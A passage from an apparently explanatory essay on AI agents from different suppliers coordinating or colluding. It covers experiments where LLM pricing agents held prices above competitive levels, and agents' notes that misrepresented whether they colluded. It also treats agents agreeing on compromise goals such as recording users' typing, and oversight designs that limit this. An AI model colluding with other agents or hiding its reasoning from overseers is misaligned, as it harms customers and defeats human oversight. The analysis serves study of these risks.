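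Some forum writers reply that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Current models can't merge, and if later ones get better at it gradually, people should notice power concentrating and could respond before the harm becomes extreme. These writers also expect people to hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. At that stage, even powerful systems would usually find it easier to work within the law than to fight.

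Gradual progress would give people more warning, but it wouldn't stop advanced systems from eventually acting as a single agent. People would also need the power to respond, and a company whose agents profit from a deal has a reason to let it continue.

History suggests that the systems may not have to merge to bargain around people. European powers often fought one another, yet they divided most of Africa with relatively little fighting among themselves, and their treaties with one another did not benefit the people they colonised. Hanson's argument requires the machines to apply the same law to people as to one another, but a law can work well among machines without applying equally to people.

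Economic self-interest might still restrain AI systems. If several compete, people can move to the one that treats them best. A single dominant system gains from leaving people enough to keep producing, and even one with no long-term interest in people may have to pay them for goods they could withhold. These reasons all depend on people producing something that AI systems want, so they are weakest for Hanson's retirees, who have little to offer and most need the law's protection.

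### Firms with several suppliers

A firm that runs agents from two suppliers needs to know whether the agents have adopted a compromise goal and how that goal would affect the firm's customers.

The firm can record what the agents do and write, but it can't reliably observe why they do it. Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes is the only feasible test at present, because nobody can fully trace how a language model reaches its decisions. They compare this with cases against human executives, where competition authorities look at conduct because they can't verify private reasoning.

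Outcomes can also mislead. Lee's four GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices had drifted so far above the cartel level that buyers stopped buying, but someone looking only at profits might have seen competition. The agents' notes were just as unreliable. DeepSeek sellers described their prices as tacit collusion even in markets that had settled near the competitive level. GPT sellers almost never mentioned collusion, so an overseer who searched the notes for the word would have missed the markets with the highest average price.

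The firm could look for a compromise goal by offering the pair new options, as in the overnight-release example. It would have to measure the effect on users separately, because two agents can follow a consistent rule that ignores users. It should also test the combination it plans to use, since Lee's mixed markets didn't behave like averages of the single-model ones. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its model.

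The firm could also leave less to negotiation. Following Drexler's arrangement, A and B could submit separate proposals, a person could choose between them, and a third system could report on how the release affects users. This would be slower, and the person might miss a compromise that the agents would have found. But A and B could no longer carry out an agreement to record users' typing without someone else's approval.

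It's also hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Lee points out that competition law generally requires an agreement when the agents belong to different firms, and the sellers in the experiment never made one. It's unclear which seller to blame, too. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's high opening price kept prices up, but DeepSeek's sellers charged six cents less and earned more. Punishing the price leader would penalize the seller that gained less, but a rule against the highest earner could penalize one that never raised its price.

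When one firm uses agents from two suppliers, each supplier could show that its own model behaved as specified and that it never saw the two agents work together. The firm chose both agents, set their permissions and could have tested them together, which is a good reason to hold it responsible, though it may need the suppliers' help to find out what went wrong.

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Both pricing papers cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Drivers paid more, but the study doesn't show differently trained agents negotiating a joint goal. Keppo and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. In the vending simulation, models from different developers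 did bargain explicitly, but the customers were simulated, and the sellers didn't share a goal, since one undercut the price floor as soon as the others agreed to it.
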